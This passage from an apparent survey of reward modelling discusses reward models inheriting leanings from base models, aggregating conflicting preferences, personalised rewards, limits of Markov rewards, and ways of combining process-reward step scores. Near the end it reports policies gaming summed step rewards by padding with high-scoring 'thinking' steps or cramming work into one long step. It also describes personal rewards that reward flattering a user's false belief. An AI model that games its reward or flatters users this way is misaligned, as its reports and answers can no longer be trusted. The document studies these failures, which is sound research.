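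They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of these two models, using the same comparisons, loss and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap. The researchers estimate that offsetting the difference between the two bases takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

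That figure doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

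The training method may also have affected the results of Christian and colleagues' own runs. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference. Their measurements also rely mainly on one-word answers, although the 2025 search found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. A gap between two reward models shows that the base model matters, but not which reward model is closer to what people value.

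### What more data can fix

Inherited leanings are soft limits because enough of the right comparisons can change a reward model's scores. Neither architecture prevents a Llama-based reward model from scoring "love" as highly as a Gemma-based one does. The kind of comparison matters as well as the number. In the word-count example, another million comparisons of 100 words with 200 would leave the two rewards as far apart as before. General preference datasets may contain few comparisons that bear on freedom and love, which could be one reason the gap narrowed slowly.

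More comparisons can't separate answers that the body represents identically. If only the first feature is visible, A and C get the same score no matter how many people compare them. Developers have to change the body, by retraining it or giving it more information, before further comparisons can help.

Developers may also miss a leaning that needs correcting, because comparing reward models with different bases reveals only the leanings on which they differ. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study also compared the ten models' rankings of several thousand people, things and concepts with rankings from a website where the public votes on them. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models but only 0.29 between a model and the public. Some of this gap may come from the comparison method, since the website's users aren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the models didn't.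 *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found similar consistency among seven other reward models. The study ordered demographic groups by how closely each model's scores matched their opinions, and the orderings had an average correlation of 0.67. Neither study shows whether the models agree because of their pretraining text, their preference data or both.

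## One reward function for people who disagree

A reward model usually receives a prompt and an answer, but no information about the person judging the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. The fitted reward gives both about the same score, which matches neither user's preference.

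In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't among the model's inputs, including the labeller's identity and the instructions the labeller was following.

### What pooled choices leave out

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone always chooses the answer they value more, labellers choose A in 60% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of A. But the average value is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B. If the minority valued B at 1,000, the fitted gap would still be 0.405.

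As with a single labeller, mistakes can provide some information about how strong preferences are. If each person instead chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. A would win 44% of comparisons overall, so the fitted reward model would give B a higher reward.

Even then, the pooled choices don't determine which answer has the higher average value. In a different population, 77% of people might value B above A by 1 point, while 23% value A above B by 10. A again wins 44% of comparisons, but now A has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with error-free choices, no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends this result to any choice model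 in which probabilities vary continuously with value, provided the data don't record who made each choice.

### Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled fit follows a well-known voting rule. In a Borda count, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. For reward models, the equivalent is an answer's average probability of winning against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in exactly this order, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for each answer. (Weighted sums of fixed features don't have this freedom, and can even reverse unanimous preferences.)

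They also give a formula that shows how this differs from average value:

Borda count of a = E[G_z(u(a, z))].

Here u(a, z) is the value of answer a to person z, and G_z converts that value into a percentile among the values z gives to all the answers. Borda count therefore averages percentiles, while average utility averages the values themselves. An answer that changes someone's life and one they only slightly prefer to the rest can both be at that person's 99th percentile.

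The two orders agree if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. They can differ when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority. Average value isn't always the better guide, though, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

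Borda count can also favour an answer that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If readers choose without error, the medium summary beats each of the others two-thirds of the time, and its fitted score is 0.69 higher. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, it wins only 50.3% of the time, and its score is only 0.013 higher. The order is still wrong, but with a KL penalty of weight 1, the effect on a policy would be about 1%.

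As with cycles, the winner can depend on which answers the developers sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about which of two answers is best, and both rank a third answer second. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two gets the higher score, even with unlimited data.

Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to come first can vote against A's closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival.

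### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal keeps the usual inputs and changes the output. Instead of one number, a distributional reward model returns a range of values that an answer might have for different people or under different instructions. One version returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and predicts

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The other, categorical version returns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. Its prediction is the chance that a random draw for a exceeds a separate draw for b, with ties counting as half.

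Both versions can express that two answers are equally good on average but that people disagree much more about one of them. But neither can recover the average values in the 60/40 example. The mean-and-variance version must give A the higher mean, because its training data contains only the fact that A wins 60% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which labellers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model isn't told which goal a labeller was applying. The researchers then gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher.

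| Reward model | Training comparisons | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

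The cautious versions rank answers by the first percentile of the predicted distribution, so an answer scores well only if nearly every plausible judgement of it is favourable. Both distributional models did worse than the single score until the researchers ranked answers this way. The figures describe how reward models rank prepared answers, and a policy trained on those models might find other ways to score well.

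The spread can reveal a conflict nobody recorded. In the mean-and-variance models, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when they were all about harmlessness, but only 53% when the two were mixed. Someone still has to find out what the conflict is about. A rule that penalizes every divisive answer would stop some jailbreaks but would probably also penalize the advice about Pell Grants.

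### A reward for each hidden group

A mixture model fits several reward functions, one for each of a few hidden groups of labellers. It trains on comparisons grouped by labeller and returns a score from each group's function. Training can alternate between estimating which group each labeller belongs to and refitting the groups' reward functions. The mixture can express that 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't generally match even the pooled choice probabilities of such a mixture.

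The groups are harder to separate when the data is anonymous. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that labellers then need to compare three answers at a time instead of two.

The policy still needs one objective. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off. In the 60/40 example, a policy that answers A with probability p gives the majority an average reward of p and the minority 10(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 10/11, so the policy answers A about 91% of the time and each group gets about 0.91.

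This result depends on numbers that can't be learned from comparisons. Adding 1 to both of the minority's values leaves all its choices unchanged, but the policy should now answer A every time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. Adding 1 to one group's values raises every answer's weighted sum by the same amount, so the order stays the same. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must first decide what counts as zero for each group.

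*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) postpones that decision. It treats the groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. There are usually many such policies, so someone still has to choose one.

### Shared features and personal weights

A few groups may not describe everybody, but a separate reward model for each person would need far too much data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a compromise:

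r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

The features φ are the same for everyone, and the weights w_h belong to person h. Developers train the features together with the weights of the labellers in the dataset. To score answers for a new person, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, using a few of that person's comparisons. The model takes a prompt, an answer and a person, and returns a score for that person, so two people can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Each person's ranking is still subject to the limits on weighted sums.

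Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model for each user did not improve its predictions, which suggests that the features must come from training that distinguishes between labellers. The test favours the method, though, because the artificial users' preferences are themselves weighted sums.

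The results for real people are weaker. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, it reports 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for one pooled reward.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. It left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. In their replication, correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that the LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures.

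They then built their own version, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part and allows negative weights. On Community Alignment, another dataset that records who made each choice, this model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the shared part. For new users, the personal part never improved on the shared one, and with only five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

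The method can find personal preferences that take the form it expects. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy on them rose from 54% to 83%. But the features came from a frozen reward model trained without distinguishing between people, and that kind of representation had worked poorly for Barreto and colleagues' artificial users. Real people may still disagree, either on features that such a model never learned or too weakly to detect with so few comparisons per person.

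Other designs drop the weighted sum. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that infers a hidden vector from a person's comparisons and feeds it to the reward model. Barreto and colleagues measured 61.5% accuracy for this approach and 61.6% for their own on new comparisons by users seen in training.

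### Named scores and a gate

ArmoRM, described earlier, uses a gate to set the weights on its 19 named scores according to the prompt, then adds the weighted scores. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first answer wins. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are −1.9 and 1.4, so the second wins.

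The separate scores show why an answer did well, which a single number can't. But the gate's only input is the prompt, so the final score is the same for everyone and can't represent disagreement between people. A large enough single-score network could compute the same final score. The advantage of this design is that developers can inspect the separate scores and change the weights.

In the jailbreak experiment, each of the two models trained on a single goal did well on one measure and badly on the other. Two separate scores would preserve both signals, provided someone recorded which goal each labeller was applying. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't test a gated combination, so their results don't show how much of either signal it would keep.

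*FaST* (2025) freezes a set of scores for individual features and learns only the weights that combine them for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) similarly adapts a mixture of specialised reward models to individuals.

### The choice that remains

One objection to all of these designs is that a policy that gives everyone the same answer must still choose that answer. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, no reward model can satisfy them all. A richer reward model moves the choice between the two answers to a later step. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

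The 60/40 example shows why the later step matters.

| Rule | What the policy answers | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average value | B | 0 | 10 |
| Worst-off group | A 91% of the time | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Each person's favourite | A or B | 1 | 10 |

A developer with separate rewards can draw up this table before training the policy, see who loses under each rule, and change the rule without collecting new comparisons. A developer with pooled comparisons can get only the first row, and the fitted scores don't show that 40% of people got nothing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a similar system, which first fits a reward for each member of a jury and then makes the collective choice in a separate stage called democratic filtering.

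The table assumes that the values 1 and 10 are known. Comparisons reveal how strongly people prefer one option only through their mistakes, so a careful labeller seems to care more than a careless one with the same values. Making the aggregation visible doesn't remove this assumption, but it lets other people question it.

### What personal rewards cost

The approach in the last row of the table avoids the conflict by giving different people different answers, but it requires data from each person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its own method with six personal reward models on only one of its benchmark families, because users in the others had not labelled any comparisons.

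The number of labellers matters as well as the number of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss for the whole population. With a fixed set of labellers, the bound doesn't shrink to zero, however many comparisons each of them makes. It shrinks to zero only as the number of labellers grows, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different person. However, fitting one person's weights takes several comparisons from that person.

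Personal rewards can also encourage flattery. Suppose someone holds a false belief and prefers answers that confirm it 90% of the time. A reward fitted to that person's choices scores the false answer 2.2 above the true one. If only 10% of labellers share the belief and the rest prefer the true answer 90% of the time, a reward fitted to everyone's choices scores the false answer 1.5 below the true one. In this case the other labellers' choices correct the mistake, but a personal reward leaves them out. Tests of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a prediction counts as right whenever it matches the person's own choice.

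Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Barreto and colleagues note that developers of a model with personal weights could add features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. Developers could then fix the weights on those features for everyone and let only the others vary, although they would have to decide which weights to fix.

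## Rewards that add up over time

A chatbot's reward model can score a finished answer as a whole. A robot or a game-playing system takes many actions in a row, and its reward model usually scores each step separately. Developers then train the policy to maximise the total. A sum of separate scores can't express many preferences about combinations of steps, such as wanting exactly one reminder about an appointment.

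### States, actions and Markov rewards

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The state contains everything needed to predict what each action will lead to. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory's total reward, or return, is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

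The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one. R is a Markov reward, which means it depends only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on anything that happened earlier.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can be based on. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on dynamic programming, which is partly why Markov rewards are popular.

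### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. She could state the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for the highest expected return;
- as an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
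- as an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

The paper proves that each way of stating a task allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Its main example has two states and two actions. Suppose an agent decides every morning and every evening whether to send a reminder, and the choice doesn't affect which state comes next. Let m₁ be the total discounted reward from sending a reminder every morning and m₀ the total from never sending one in the morning. Let e₁ and e₀ be the same totals for evenings. The four policies then earn:

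| | Evening reminder | No evening reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Morning reminder | m₁ + e₁ | m₁ + e₀ |
| No morning reminder | m₀ + e₁ | m₀ + e₀ |

Each diagonal of this table adds up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀. Suppose every policy is acceptable except silence, so the other three must tie at some value v. The two policies that send one reminder a day form one diagonal, which adds up to 2v. The other diagonal must also add up to 2v, and sending two reminders a day earns v, so silence earns v as well. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie for best therefore makes silence tie with them.

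If Alice drops the requirement that the acceptable policies tie and asks only that each get more reward than the forbidden one, a reward of 1 per reminder works, although it makes two reminders a day the best policy. If she wants exactly one reminder a day, even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet. Both policies with one reminder would have to get more reward than the policies with none and with two, but the two pairs have the same total reward.

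In another example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The right move in one square then depends on what the agent does in the others, and a Markov reward can't express that dependence.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also provides a test for whether a Markov reward can express a given task. A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, with later visits discounted. A Markov reward therefore ranks policies the way a linear reward ranks answers. The task becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task's description, but that description can be very long. With ten states and four actions, a complete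 ordering must rank more than a million policies.

In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random and tested whether a reward could express each set. Some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks people care about may be easier or harder to express than random ones. The researchers also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them.

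### Several objectives, risk and possibility

A Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. They apply this stricter standard to three kinds of task.

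When there are several objectives, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can rank policies only by a weighted sum of the separate totals. It therefore cannot give one objective strict priority over another, or express the goal of maximising one while keeping another above a threshold. Except in trivial cases, it also cannot express the goal of maximising the smallest total. A robot that serves two customers and wants to maximise the smaller customer's total should help whoever has received less so far, but the current state may not show who that is. The rule of protecting the worst-off group, discussed earlier, also maximises the smallest value.

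Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. The first unit earned then adds 1 to utility and the second adds only 0.41, so the reward for a step would have to depend on how much the agent had already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return under one must equal the return under the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. So, except for trivial rewards, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications use.

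The remaining tasks depend on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But these states differ between environments, so no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in all of them. Skalse and Abate argue that making such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unfamiliar environments. This objection may matter less to a designer who knows the environment well.

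### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply by working out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their axioms come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

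- Completeness: for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

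Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, which assigns each history a number so that preferred lotteries have higher average utility. If the reward can depend on the whole history, it can equal the change in u at each step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If the same step t comes before two different histories, it must multiply the difference in their utilities by a fixed amount γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when utility has the form

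u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards whose discount may vary from step to step.

The preference for exactly one reminder violates the fifth axiom. An evening reminder is better than none after a silent morning, but worse than none after a morning reminder. The morning reminder reverses the sign of the difference between the two evenings, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

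Adding history to the state fixes this. If the state also records whether the agent has already sent a reminder that day, the reward function can reward an evening reminder only when the agent sent none in the morning. Recording the total earned so far similarly lets a Markov reward express risk aversion.

This doesn't fix every case. Abel and colleagues describe a task in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches, but only one is acceptable. They produce identical histories, so no record of the past can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption, because their account of goals concerns only what happens.

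Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize its average fare per trip while keeping average energy use to at most 10 units.

| Way of driving | Average fare | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| Half A, half C | 7.5 | 6 |
| Half B, half C | 8.5 | 8 |

The company prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But it prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, because both mixtures meet the limit and the one with B earns more. No utility function over histories can match these choices, even if it takes the whole past into account. A reward with memory can penalise every trip that uses more than 10 units, but this limits each trip rather than the average. Developers who want to limit the average can use algorithms designed for such constraints, which keep the two totals separate.

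### Giving the reward a memory

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Markov reward can't easily express the desire to keep a promise or the value of a coherent life story unless the state is carefully designed. A utility function over complete histories is more flexible, but this makes it hard to learn. For any observed sequence of actions, one such function gives that sequence a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0. It fits the data perfectly but provides no guidance in a new situation. The function must also assign a utility to every possible sequence, and even with only two actions to choose from at each step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 actions.

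A reward machine provides limited memory through a finite set of internal states. It moves between them when specified events occur, and each move gives a fixed reward. For the reminder task, the machine needs two states, "none sent today" and "already sent". The day's first reminder gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to "already sent", where another reminder subtracts 1. If rewards within a day aren't discounted, the day's total is 0 for no reminders, 1 for one reminder at either time of day, and 0 for two. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example with three office tasks, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 10 if the agent completes them in the right order.

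*RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the reward is Markov again once the machine's internal state counts as part of the environment's state. The policy needs the machine's state too, because an agent that can't tell whether it has sent a reminder won't know whether to send another. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the correct machine state to the agent's observations solves this problem.

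Reward machines can track only a finite number of situations, and they respond only to events that someone has defined. Their rewards are also fixed numbers, so they can't represent payoffs that vary by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to handle such payoffs.

Neural networks can learn what to remember. A recurrent reward model carries a vector from one step to the next and updates it along the way, so the reward for a step can depend on earlier ones. Preference Transformer uses attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another. It calculates a reward for each step from that step and those before it, then gives each step a weight that depends on the whole clip. A clip's score is

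w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n.

If a viewer judges a driving clip almost entirely by one near miss, the model can give that moment most of the weight, whereas an ordinary sum weights every moment equally. The learned memory may also store coincidences from the training clips, which a two-state reward machine for reminders cannot represent.

### Scoring clips by regret

Another approach keeps the reward Markov but changes the assumption about how people compare clips. Christiano and colleagues, like many researchers since, assumed that a person tends to choose the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this assumption seems wrong. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall. In another, a car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The second clip has the lower total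 reward, but most people would probably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V(s) is the highest total reward available from state s onwards. The probability of choosing clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

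Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every move until it reaches its destination. One clip shows two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away from it. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. But the first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

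Summed rewards also leave a constant undetermined. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. But each move now earns 1 instead of losing 1, so the best policy is to avoid the destination and keep moving forever. Such a constant is harmless when a reward model scores only complete answers to a prompt, but it can reverse the goal when an agent's actions determine how long the task lasts. Regret doesn't have this problem because adding the constant changes which moves are best, and therefore the predictions.

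Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the choice the person made a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often with fewer than about 100 comparisons. With 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving.

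The researchers had taught participants what each event was worth in dollars, so the test shows only that regret was better at predicting how people with that knowledge compared clips. It doesn't show that people's own values add up over time. The regret model also relies on people recognising good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand well. Fitting the model takes more computation too, because it requires an estimate of V for every reward considered during training.

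The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, provided actions have predictable results. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If it continues, an answer that earns immediate approval but leads the user to take a wrong approach has both a high reward for that turn and a high regret.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

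Developers sometimes restrict a reward on purpose. Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly presses a "right" button to move through a row of rooms to the one at the far right. A reward of 1 for pressing that button explains the behaviour, and so does a reward for being in the far-right room. If someone swaps the buttons, a policy trained on the button reward will walk away from the goal, while one trained on the room reward can learn the new controls and still reach it.

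The ambiguity arises because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. For any function h of the state, a designer can add

γh(next state) − h(current state)

to the reward without changing which policy is best. Along a trajectory, each h term cancels with one from the following step, leaving only −h(start), which is the same for every policy. If h is the room number and γ is 1, this addition pays 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. A reward model that sees the state and action, but not the next state, can represent the addition as a payment for pressing a button. That representation is correct only while the buttons keep their original effects.

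Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by splitting the function it learns from demonstrations into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. During training, one network tries to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy tries to imitate the demonstrator. Afterwards, developers keep g and discard h. Because g doesn't take actions as input, it can't reward a button press, and developers can use it to train a new policy when the dynamics change. The theory behind this assumes that actions have predictable results and that the true reward depends only on the state. If the demonstrator also cares about how the agent acts, for instance because one button is tiring to press, g can't express that unless the state includes the tiredness.

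### Whole answers and separate steps

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token, so the final state contains the whole answer. A reward for a whole answer can depend on any combination of its parts, so it can favour answers that contain exactly one reminder. Similarly, Skalse and Abate point out that in an environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each end point, a Markov reward can express any transformation of another reward's total, including the square root. The score still can't reflect preferences about longer periods, such as not wanting to hear the same joke every day, unless the prompt includes the earlier conversations.

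If a process reward model's step scores could take any value and depend on all the text so far, each score could equal the change in utility at that step, and the scores could add up to any total for the whole answer. (DPO's implicit reward is also a sum, taken over tokens.) But developers usually train process reward models to judge whether each step is correct, then combine the judgements with a fixed rule. That rule again limits which answers can score highest.

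For example, suppose a model scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1. One solution has two steps, and the second is doubtful. Another has ten sound steps. A third has twelve steps, and one in the middle is almost certainly wrong.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.4 | Ten steps at 0.9 | Eleven steps at 0.9, one at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
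| Mean | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Last step | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks the solution with the error highest, because its extra steps more than make up for the bad one. The product ranks the short, doubtful solution highest. This is the right choice if the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, since ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct have only a 35% chance of all being correct. If 0.9 is just the score the model gives to any step that looks fine, the product unfairly penalises length. The minimum ranks the ten sound steps highest, but it can't distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from one with five.

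Taking the logarithm of the product also turns it into a sum, of the logarithms of the step scores. The minimum isn't additive in this way, because how much a weak step lowers it depends on the lowest score so far. A step-by-step reward would therefore need a record of that score.

Developers often use these rules to pick the best of several finished answers, but no rule is standard. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the score of the last step, while *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that give real-valued scores.

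The choice of rule for combining step scores often makes little difference to accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of all the step scores to select the best of eight answers from each of four language models, and the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that taking the maximum worked poorly, as one would expect, since one good step doesn't make a faulty argument correct. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. For models that reason about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules and found that the geometric mean was the best or close to it. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, so adding steps of the same quality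 doesn't lower it.

The rule for combining step scores can matter much more when developers train a policy on the combined score than when they use it to choose among existing answers. Existing answers from the same model to the same question may have similar numbers of steps, but training can change the number and kind of steps the policy writes. Adding a step that scores 0.9 raises the sum by 0.9, cuts the product by a tenth, and leaves the minimum unchanged unless every other step scores above 0.9.

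*Stop Summation* (2025) observed this kind of exploitation in training. The process reward model gave "thinking" steps much higher scores than other steps, and adding up the rewards widened the difference. The policy wrote more thinking steps and fewer that attempted a solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that when rewards are summed, a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones. *Stop Summation* instead bases credit on the minimum reward, so that one bad step sharply lowers the value of the whole chain. It also reports a failure with a different cause, in which the training method penalised answers with more steps and the policy learned to put everything into one extremely long step.

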